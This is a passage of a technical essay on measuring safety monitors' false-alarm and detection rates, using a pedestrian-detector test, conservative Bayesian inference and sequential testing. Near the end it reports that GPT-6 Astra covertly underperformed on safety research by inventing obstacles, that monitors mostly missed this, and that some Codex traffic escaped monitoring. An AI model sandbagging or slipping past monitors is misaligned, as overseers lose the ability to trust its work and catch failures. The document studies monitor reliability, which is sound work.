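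Testers should define the causes of failure before they see which failures the monitor missed. Separating the two mislabelled pedestrians from the rest leaves 29 detections out of 29, and the interval then begins at 88%. If testers had created that group by removing the misses, the 88% would be meaningless. The division is easier to defend because it follows from the wording of the rule, which Yang and Wang wrote before the test.

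An overall rate can also hide opposite changes in the rates it combines. In *SAFEMANIP*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used monitors to count how often robots broke safety rules while handling household objects, and divided each count by the number of situations in which the rule applied. When they trained one robot model in three different ways, the overall rate stayed between 4.9% and 5.5%. But training on demonstrations of the test tasks reduced the rate for unstable grasps from 4.4% to 2.5% and raised the rate for failing to get objects or liquids into their containers from 3.8% to 8.2%. The overall rate stayed steady because two other kinds of situation made up 88% of the total. The same could happen to a monitor's detection rate if a new version caught more failures of one kind and fewer of another.

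### One version and one threshold

Both rates must describe the same version of a monitor at the same threshold. Suppose a monitor's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in normal drives and on 2 in drives with a failure.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | 84% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% |

A developer who measured false alarms at a threshold of 2.5 and detection at a threshold of 1.0 would report a 0.6% false alarm rate and an 84% detection rate, but no single threshold gives this monitor both. Readers can make the same mistake by combining published results from different versions of a system. The best-known test of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers involved a prototype that refused far more requests than the version with the low published refusal rate.

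Thresholds in real monitors can matter just as much. One of Huang and colleagues' monitors ignores forbidden contacts shorter than a set time limit. The monitors agreed with a human reviewer in all 100 checked cases when this limit was one second or less, but in only 75 when it was two seconds. Changing six other thresholds made no difference in these cases, so developers cannot assume that every setting matters or that none does.

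A low false-positive rate alone may mean that the monitor hardly ever raises an alarm. Huang and colleagues considered this possibility when they ran their monitors on recordings of people steering robots through successful tasks. The monitors flagged 0.73% of cases in one collection and 0.10% in another, compared with 6.6% and 0.8% when AI models controlled the robots. If the monitors had flagged nothing, Huang and colleagues would have suspected that the monitors did not work, because people also bump into things. Yang and Wang's result of zero false alarms does not raise this suspicion, because the same monitor raised 29 correct alarms in the challenging drives.

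Huang and colleagues then had a reviewer check all 81 flagged cases in the human recordings, and the reviewer confirmed every one. This is good evidence that false alarms were rare. The reviewer also checked 19 unflagged cases and found no missed violations, but 19 cases are too few to rule out missed violations in up to 15% of the rest. The reviewer could also see the monitors' verdicts and reasons, which may have encouraged agreement.

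Developers can also publish the scores behind the alarms, as the FDA recommends for medical tests that turn a measurement into a yes or no. Yang and Wang's monitor already calculates a margin that measures how far the detector's output is from breaking the rule. The absence of false alarms would be more reassuring if the detector had been confident enough in 99% of frames even in the worst nominal drive than if it had only just met the required 90% in several drives.

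### Two bounds that hold together

After 100 nominal drives without a false alarm, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is 2.95%. After 29 detections in 31 failures, the corresponding lower bound on the detection rate is 81.1%. Each bound would be wrong in at most 5% of repeated tests, but at least one of the two could be wrong in nearly 10%.

To keep that risk below 5%, testers can allow a 2.5% risk for each bound. *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons* (2021) describes this method, called the Bonferroni adjustment, for medical tests. The bounds become 3.62% for false alarms and 78.6% for detection, which are also the ends of the two-sided intervals. Yang and Wang's limit of 3.6% is therefore right for a joint claim that the detection rate is also at least 78.6%.

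Testers do not need to divide the 5% if they only want to decide whether a monitor meets two targets set in advance. *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies* makes this distinction, and *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort Diagnostic Accuracy Study* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers compare each rate with its own minimum standard and accept the test only if it meets both.

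Suppose the targets were a false-positive rate below 3% and a detection rate above 80%. The pedestrian monitor would pass because its separate bounds are 2.95% and 81.1%, even though its joint bounds of 3.62% and 78.6% miss both targets. Using the separate bounds is valid here because a monitor must meet both targets to pass. If its true rate misses one target, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the comparison for that target, and requiring it to pass the other comparison too cannot raise that chance. But Yang and Wang name no such targets, and almost any monitor could pass if someone chose the targets after seeing the results.

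An operator also needs both rates to interpret an alarm, because an alarm multiplies the odds of a real failure by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. At the joint bounds this factor is about 22, but it applies only if both rates hold in the conditions where the alarm sounds. If the false-positive rate in rain were 30% and the detection rate were unchanged, an alarm in rain would raise the odds by a factor of only 2.6.

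Kaur makes a similar point about teams that try to provoke harmful output from language models. Suppose one team succeeds with 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails with a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. If a second team succeeds with 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure raises those odds by a factor of only 1.5. A report that gave only the 90% figure would make the two teams' results look equally informative.

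### What existing reporting rules require

Medical journals have had a common standard for reporting the accuracy of diagnostic tests since 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) updated it to a list of 30 items. Authors should publish the full table of four outcomes and an interval for each estimate, and say whether they set the threshold in advance. They should also say whether the people who decided who was ill knew the test results, as Huang and colleagues' reviewer did.

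The list would also have exposed the gaps in the pedestrian results. It requires authors to describe how severe the disease was in the patients who had it, and what other conditions the remaining patients had. For a monitor, this means describing the kinds of failure in the test, and the rain, glare or hidden pedestrians in drives without a failure. Bossuyt and colleagues ask for this information because a diagnostic test's detection and false-positive rates vary with the patients.

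The FDA's guidance says developers should give fractions as well as percentages, such as 29/31 beside 93.5%, and account for every case they left out. They should also test the final version of the device and report results separately for relevant subgroups. The guidance reserves the word "specificity" for results in people the test is intended for who don't have the disease. Yang and Wang claim "100% specificity" from clear-weather drives, which cover only part of the intended use if the car is also meant to drive in rain.

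Zaratiana and colleagues re-examined only the cases in which the test and the reference disagreed. The FDA also warns against correcting results this way, and it knows of no valid way to estimate the two rates from such a review. Reviewers must also check at least some of the cases in which the test and the reference agree, since both may be wrong.

These medical rules barely cover related trials. The FDA's guidance assumes one sample per patient and refers anyone with several to the agency's statisticians. Kaur's template for language-model tests that found no harm has 22 fields, including the unit of a trial, the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between related prompts. Evaluators give the exact upper bound and a second bound that allows for the correlation. They also report how often the same procedure finds harm in a model known to be capable of it, and state the strongest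 claim their numbers support.

The template covers only one error rate, so it cannot replace the medical table of four outcomes. But it would fill the main gap in the medical rules when they are applied to monitors, where thousands of frames may come from a few drives. Kaur says evaluators already have most of the necessary information. Even so, a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact number of trials, and none of the documents gave the correlation.

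A checklist alone may not change this much. Bossuyt and colleagues report that studies published after the first version of their standard included only 1.4 more of its items on average. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has since added or changed 18 items for AI-based tests. According to *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, authors should now state whether their data match the mix of cases expected in use. In one completed copy of this checklist, the lines for intended sample size and error analysis are blank, so a reader can at least see what is missing.

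### A report of the pedestrian test

Under these rules, a report of Yang and Wang's experiment could look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Monitor | One rule for a YOLOv4 pedestrian detector: confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames, within 30 metres |
| Unit of a trial | One simulated drive in CARLA |
| Reference for failure | The monitor's own rule, apparently supplemented by the simulator's record; not fully described |
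| Nominal drives without a failure | 0 false alarms in 100 (95% interval 0% to 3.6%), or in 99 if one drive contained a failure (0% to 3.7%) |
| Nominal drives with a failure | None or one; outcome not reported |
| Challenging drives with a failure | 29 of 31 detected, 93.5% (95% interval 78.6% to 99.2%) |
| Detection by cause | Mislabelled pedestrians 0 of 2, all other causes 29 of 29; no separate counts for glare, fog, rain or hidden pedestrians |
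| Challenging drives without a failure | 69 drives; number of false alarms not reported |
| Separate test data | Not stated; engineers tuned the monitor on both nominal and difficult data |
| Related trials | Number of scenario templates not stated; the intervals assume independent drives |
| Match with real driving | Not measured |

The report should then state the claim together with its conditions:

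*If the drives were independent, the reference for failure was sound and no test drive was used for tuning, we can say with 95% confidence that both of the following hold. This version of the monitor raises a false alarm in at most 3.7% of failure-free nominal drives from our program, and it detects at least 78% of failures in our challenging drives, provided that the causes of failure occur in the same proportions as in the test. We have not established a false-positive rate for difficult conditions, or either rate for real streets.*

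## What can add to the evidence from trials?

The limits for the pedestrian monitor come entirely from counting drives. Engineers usually have other evidence too. They may have built similar monitors before, they can check the program mathematically, and they can observe how it performs after release. This evidence can strengthen a claim about the false-positive rate, but it brings assumptions that a simple count does not need.

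### A partial belief instead of a full prior

After a test with no failures, the probability of a given failure rate depends heavily on the prior. Few assessors could defend a complete prior, but many could defend a single statement based on how similar projects turned out, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only this partial belief and assumes the most pessimistic prior consistent with it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, extended the method to tests that include failures.

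For a clean test, the calculation has four steps:

1. The assessor states the partial belief. Here, the rate is at most 0.1% with a probability of 80%, and the other 20% may lie anywhere above that.
2. The assessor chooses a claim, for example that the rate is at most 1%.
3. Among all the priors that fit the belief, the assessor finds the one that leaves the claim least probable after the test. This prior puts the whole 80% at exactly 0.1%, where a clean run is less likely than at any lower rate. It puts the whole 20% just above 1%, where a clean run is more likely than at any other rate that makes the claim false.
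4. The assessor combines this prior with the data by Bayes' rule.

For 100 clean trials, the result is:

(0.8 × 0.999^100) ÷ (0.8 × 0.999^100 + 0.2 × 0.99^100) = 0.91

Anyone who holds the partial belief should therefore be at least 91% sure that the rate is at most 1%, whatever the rest of their prior looks like. The number of clean trials that raises this figure to 95% depends heavily on the starting belief:

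| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% | Clean trials for a 95% probability that it is at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

The ordinary calculation, which uses no prior, requires 299. The conservative method can require fewer because it uses more information.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods for self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Without a prior, a developer needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe. If an assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor starts out only 10% confident of that, the developer needs 476 million miles.

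The partial belief also limits what any test can show. An assessor who has stated only that the rate is probably at most 0.1% can never conclude that it is below 0.05%, even after a million trials without a failure, because the least favourable prior gives no probability to rates that low.

A single false alarm greatly increases the number of trials this method requires. The least favourable prior then puts the 80% at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, where a false alarm is least likely. If that rate is 0.001%, the assessor who began at 80% needs 845 trials with one false alarm, instead of 173 with none. If the assessor cannot rule out a rate of zero, no number of further trials is enough, so anyone using the method after a false alarm must also justify a lowest possible rate above zero.

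### Doubts about independence

The calculation so far assumes independent trials. The design effect corrects for a known amount of correlation, but assessors often don't know whether the trials are correlated. Salako and Zhao let the assessor express that doubt as a probability. Their model has two unknowns: the probability that a trial fails, and the probability that a trial fails when the previous one failed. If the second is higher than the first, failures cluster and the trials are positively correlated.

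Suppose the assessor is 80% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 0.1%, and gives some probability to positively related trials. Salako and Zhao's method then gives these lowest probabilities that the rate is at most 1%:

| Clean trials | No doubt about independence | 1% doubt | 20% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 91% | 90% | 79% |
| 500 | 99.7% | 98% | 71% |
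| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 60% |
| 5,000 | Over 99.9% | 35% | 3% |

An assessor with a 1% doubt becomes more confident at first and then less, while one with a 20% doubt is already slightly less confident after 100 clean trials than at the start. Salako and Zhao conclude that assessors need enough confidence before testing begins, because otherwise even favourable results will eventually lower their confidence in the system.

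The reason is that a very long run without false alarms becomes hard to explain if the trials are independent. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has less than a 1% chance of giving no false alarms in 5,000 independent trials. But if all the trials must have the same outcome, a monitor with a rate just above 1% has about a 99% chance of giving none. Dependence between the trials, though initially thought unlikely, therefore becomes the more probable explanation. Salako and Zhao mention that trials could be dependent in practice because the test cases are all easy or because the procedure for recognising failures is faulty. The pedestrian experiment may have had a faulty procedure, because the monitor's own rule may have been used to decide which alarms were false.

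Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper limit on the failure rate. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system has passed 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the limit at 99% confidence is 0.0047%. If there is a prior probability of just 0.35% that the tests are positively correlated, the limit rises to about 10%.

Even one false alarm among many silent trials shows that the trials are not all bound to turn out alike. Further silent trials can then eventually raise confidence in the monitor almost to certainty, but this may take a very large number of trials, especially if several false alarms come one after another.

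These figures describe the worst case that the stated beliefs allow, so a fall in confidence means that more trials of the same kind cannot settle the assessor's doubt, not that the monitor is probably bad. The assessor would learn more by checking the test itself, for example by inserting a known false alarm to see whether the testers' procedure records it.

### Does the prior carry the conclusion?

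In the self-driving car example, 69 million miles of driving raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, which only about doubles the odds, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. Critics can fairly object that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior, since someone who rejects the initial 90% has little reason to accept the 95%.

A complete prior requires even more judgment without evidence than conservative Bayesian inference does, and that judgment is harder to see. The uniform prior, for example, gives a probability to every range of rates, including many about which nobody has evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the prior to one or two numbers that people can dispute. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains where such a number could come from. Assessors can take similar systems that engineers had proved free of safety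 faults and find the share in which no such faults appeared after long use. They should then lower that figure to allow for weaknesses in the records, but can raise it again if the system runs in simulation without failures.

This addresses the objection that the prior is arbitrary, but good evidence for the prior may still be missing. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had worked out how to support beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars.

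The objection matters much less for modest targets. An assessor who began with only 10% confidence in the monitor would be 95% sure of a rate below 1% after 569 independent clean drives. Developers can run that many in a simulator, so they can run enough to convince an assessor with the most sceptical prior that anyone seriously defends. They cannot easily drive 476 million miles on real roads.

Assessors also have to find the least favourable prior again whenever the question changes. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for "Is the rate below this limit?" differs from the one for "What rate should we expect?" Reusing the first prior to answer the second question gives a result that looks cautious but is too optimistic.

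### Proving that the monitor follows its rule

A proof can cover every situation a monitor may meet, including those that trials did not sample. Yang and Wang generated their monitor from a rule in a formal language, so engineers can define exactly what correct code would do. The program must raise an alarm for every possible sequence of detector outputs that breaks the rule and stay silent for all others.

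To prove this, engineers first state what the program's memory should contain after each frame, such as how long a pedestrian has been in the cone and in how many of those frames the detector's confidence was too low. They then show that the memory is correct at the start of a drive, and that if it is correct after one frame, it is also correct after the next, so it must be correct throughout a drive of any length. If the proof also accounts for the largest number the computer can store, it rules out faults like the counter that returns to zero after 65,535. Yang and Wang's cross-check against an offline evaluation of the rule could reveal only the coding errors that affected the runs they compared.

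However, the proof shows only that the program applies the rule correctly. Perfect code would still have missed the two mislabelled pedestrians, because the rule does not cover them. A wrong rule can also cause false alarms. If the output breaks the rule whenever the detector mistakes a signpost for a pedestrian, a monitor proven to apply that rule will raise a false alarm every time.

The proof also does not show that the program's inputs are accurate. If a badly adjusted sensor reports that a pedestrian 20 metres away is at 35 metres, the monitor treats the pedestrian as outside the 30-metre cone and ignores the detector's errors, as it was designed to do. A lost frame or a faulty processor can also make the monitor fail, even if its program has been proved correct. Engineers need other evidence that the sensors and other hardware work, including trials with real cameras.

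Many monitors cannot be proved correct because nobody has defined precisely what they should detect. For example, nobody has a formula that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so engineers cannot prove that a language-model monitor recognises every harmful request. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with the machine-learning parts of a car. They are more hopeful about proofs for simple safety subsystems, such as one that only brings the car to a stop.

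Where a proof is possible, it can support a prior that gives some probability to a rate of exactly zero. Salako and Zhao give the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system that an assessor is 70% confident has no faults. Clean tests cannot lower that confidence, because a system without faults can pass any number of them. If the assessor of the pedestrian monitor were 80% confident that the rate is exactly zero and had a 1% doubt that the trials are independent, clean trials would raise the lowest probability that the rate is below 1% towards 98.8%. With a 20% doubt, that lowest probability would stay at about 80% however long the test ran.

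A proof of the code alone may justify near certainty that the program follows its rule, but the rule itself may be wrong, and the assessor must count that as a fault. The proof therefore may give little evidence of how often the car will brake for a signpost.

### Release in stages

Using a monitor in normal operation provides evidence about real streets and real users that neither a proof nor a simulator can supply. Systems may also behave differently in use than in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that some AI models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A developer who releases a monitor to everyone at once gets this evidence quickly but exposes everyone to its faults. In a staged release, a few users face the risk first, and each period without trouble supports releasing the monitor to somewhat more users.

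Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini turned this idea into a calculation in 2022. Salako and Muhammad (2026) summarise the method, called "confidence bootstrapping", in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. At each stage, conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower limit on the probability that a stated amount of further operation will be free of failures.

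Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a monitor will never cause a dangerous stop, and has no idea how often it will do so otherwise. Before release, the probability that the first stage will be free of dangerous stops could be as low as 90%, so the developer should keep that stage small. After 1,000 drives without a dangerous stop, the probability that the next 1,000 will also be free of them is at least 97.4%. This lower limit is the same each time the developer doubles the total number of drives, provided there have been no dangerous stops so far. Under the uniform prior, the probability would be only about 50%. But if the developer jumps from 1,000 drives to 100,000, the lower limit is 90.5%, barely above the 90% before the first drive.

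This assumes that conditions stay the same from stage to stage, although a new stage often brings new streets or a new version of the software. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles cars with 69 million fatality-free miles in one city would need to support the same claim in another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the cars, the cars need no more miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, they need about 19 million more, and at 80% confidence they need about 170 million more.

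That is more than the 69 million miles that were enough in the first city, where the assessor had a strong prior belief in the cars' safety. For the second city, the assessor has only the weaker belief that the cars are probably no less safe there. After a certain point, more clean miles in the first city increase the number required in the second, because an extremely long clean record suggests that the first city was unusually safe and the cars may well do worse elsewhere. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software in the same city.

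AI companies also release systems in stages, though not necessarily by such a formula. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. A model first runs in isolated research environments, then employees use it, and finally outside users get access. The model must pass a safety review at each step. Employees and the public use a model for different purposes, so a period without incidents inside the company, like the miles in the first city, is limited evidence of what will happen at the next stage.

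### Counting that allows repeated looks

During operation, people look at the results every day and may stop or expand the release at any time. Ordinary confidence limits are not valid when they do this, because each extra chance to stop at a favourable moment raises the risk of error.

A method based on betting solves this problem. Suppose a developer wants to show that the false-positive rate is below 1%. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets before each drive that it will pass without a false alarm. After the drive, the wealth changes as follows:

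new wealth = old wealth × (1 + s × (0.01 − a))

Here a is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and s sets the size of the bet. With s = 0.5, a clean drive multiplies the wealth by 1.005 and a false alarm multiplies it by 0.505. If the true rate is 1% or more, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the probability that the wealth will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The developer can therefore check after every drive, stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and claim a rate below 1% with at most a 5% risk of error.

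This takes 601 clean drives, about twice as many as the fixed plan, but a false alarm adds about 137 clean drives to the number required instead of ending the test. If the developer makes the largest possible bet, 299 clean drives are enough, but a single false alarm reduces the wealth to zero.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) uses such a bet in the opposite direction, to detect when a question-answering service has become less reliable than promised. The gambler bets that the service's answers will omit the correct one more often than a stated limit. The gambler's wealth carries over when the operator changes the language model, so installing an update cannot erase bad evidence.

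Each new version also needs fresh calibration data, and all the calibrations share one limit on the total risk of error. If an operator certified 100 versions separately with a 5% risk each, the chance of at least one wrong certificate would be 99.4%. In replayed tests with a total risk of 5%, Dubey and Huo's monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change and in none of the 222 runs without a harmful change.

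Dubey and Huo's method accounts for repeated looks at the data but not for bad sampling, such as counting the frames of one drive as separate trials. It also requires the correct answer to every question counted, which is often the hardest requirement to meet for a safety monitor in operation.

### What would have happened without the alarm?

When a monitor stops a car, nobody sees what the car would have done otherwise. If the drive ends safely, the stop may have prevented an accident or been unnecessary. Testers can avoid this problem before release by having the monitor record alarms without stopping the car. Once the alarms take effect, someone has to judge each one by estimating what would have happened without it.

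Salako and Muhammad illustrate the procedure with a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. If it allows the movement, later recordings usually show whether this was right. If it intervenes, assessors have to use the data recorded beforehand to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, and estimate how other drivers would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the answer depends on the simulation and may not be definitive.

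An invented log in their article contains two interventions in a row. In the first, the car was 23.1 metres from an object and approaching it at 7.5 metres per second. In the second, it was 22.4 metres away and approaching at 7.3 metres per second. At those speeds, the car would have reached the object in just over three seconds either time. Yet the first intervention is logged as correct and the second as a false alarm. The difference may be legitimate, because the monitor receives more data than these two numbers, but such close cases make the count depend on the simulation.

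The main example, also hypothetical, is a log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses. If a different simulation reclassified one correct intervention as a false alarm, the number of false alarms would rise by half, to three. With so few errors, uncertainty about a single label can matter as much as thousands more decisions. Assessors should therefore fix the rules for the simulation before they see the alarms, and report how many cases were borderline.

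### Looking for missed failures

Missed failures are harder to count than false alarms because no alarm draws attention to them. Accidents and complaints reveal some, but many go unnoticed. To estimate how many, developers have to examine a random sample of the cases in which the monitor raised no alarm.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes the company's layered monitoring, which begins with activation probes. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag to the next reviewer, an AI model. Diario TI's *OpenAI* adds that the company is still testing whether the probes can detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour. The most advanced training runs and internal use of the coding agent Codex skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer.

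If a 5% sample reveals three missed failures, the best estimate is 60 in total. If it reveals none, we can say with 95% confidence only that there were fewer than 59, because with 59 the chance of the sample containing none would be just under 5%. In Salako and Muhammad's example, with two missed failures in 50,000 decisions, a 5% sample would have a 90% chance of containing neither.

These figures are valid only if the reviewer recognises every missed failure in the sample. OpenAI has published a case that casts doubt on this. Its researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was inventing obstacles and abandoning working solutions in safety research. In a passage quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, they report that OpenAI's monitors did not flag this as misalignment in most of the sessions. If the second reviewer misses the same kinds of failure as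 the first, a larger sample will not reveal them. Some of the random cases should therefore go to people or to a reviewer that works differently.

The sample must also come from all activity, including activity that never reached the monitor. Diario TI reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's earlier system and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have monitored between May and July may have escaped review. The monitor did not check the points at which an agent shortened its own record of the conversation. A random review of cases that had passed the monitor would not have included this traffic. OpenAI says it has since corrected most of the weaknesses.

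### Why a log should separate the two errors

Even a complete record of errors can mislead if it does not distinguish false alarms from misses. Salako and Muhammad found that when assessors know only the total, such as four errors in 50,000 decisions, using conservative Bayesian inference to be careful can make them overconfident.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the total error rate is at most 0.01%, and certain that neither kind of error is rarer than one in a million decisions. The claim is that the total rate is at most 0.05%. Salako and Muhammad's method gives these lowest probabilities for the claim:

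| Four errors in 50,000 decisions | Lowest probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Log gives only the total | 99.3% |
| Two false alarms and two misses | 99.3% |
| Three of one kind and one of the other | 98.5% |
| Four of one kind and none of the other | 6.6% |

An assessor who knows only the total number of errors will get the right answer if the four errors were evenly divided between misses and false alarms, but a far too optimistic one if all four were false alarms. The partial belief allows for a good monitor whose errors are almost all misses. That monitor would be extremely unlikely to produce four false alarms and no misses, so this pattern would count heavily against the claim, but the total doesn't reveal it. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to calculate the result for every possible division of the errors and use the lowest, which here is 6.6%. If the log had recorded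 an even division, the assessor could have claimed 99.3%.

Knowing the kind of error makes no difference if there are no errors, but it can matter greatly after just one. In Salako and Muhammad's example with very strict targets, a monitor makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the log records the kind of error, the monitor needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to restore 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as in the calculation based only on the total number of errors. If the assessor cannot give a lowest possible rate for each kind of error, no amount of further testing is enough.

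The size of these differences depends on the lowest rates that the assessor assumes, which are hard to establish. The extreme results therefore reflect the assessor's weak assumptions more than the monitor itself. But recording the kind of each error takes little extra work once someone has judged the case. Salako and Muhammad's calculation also combines both kinds into a single rate, which treats a needless stop as equal to a missed pedestrian, and it assumes that every label is correct.
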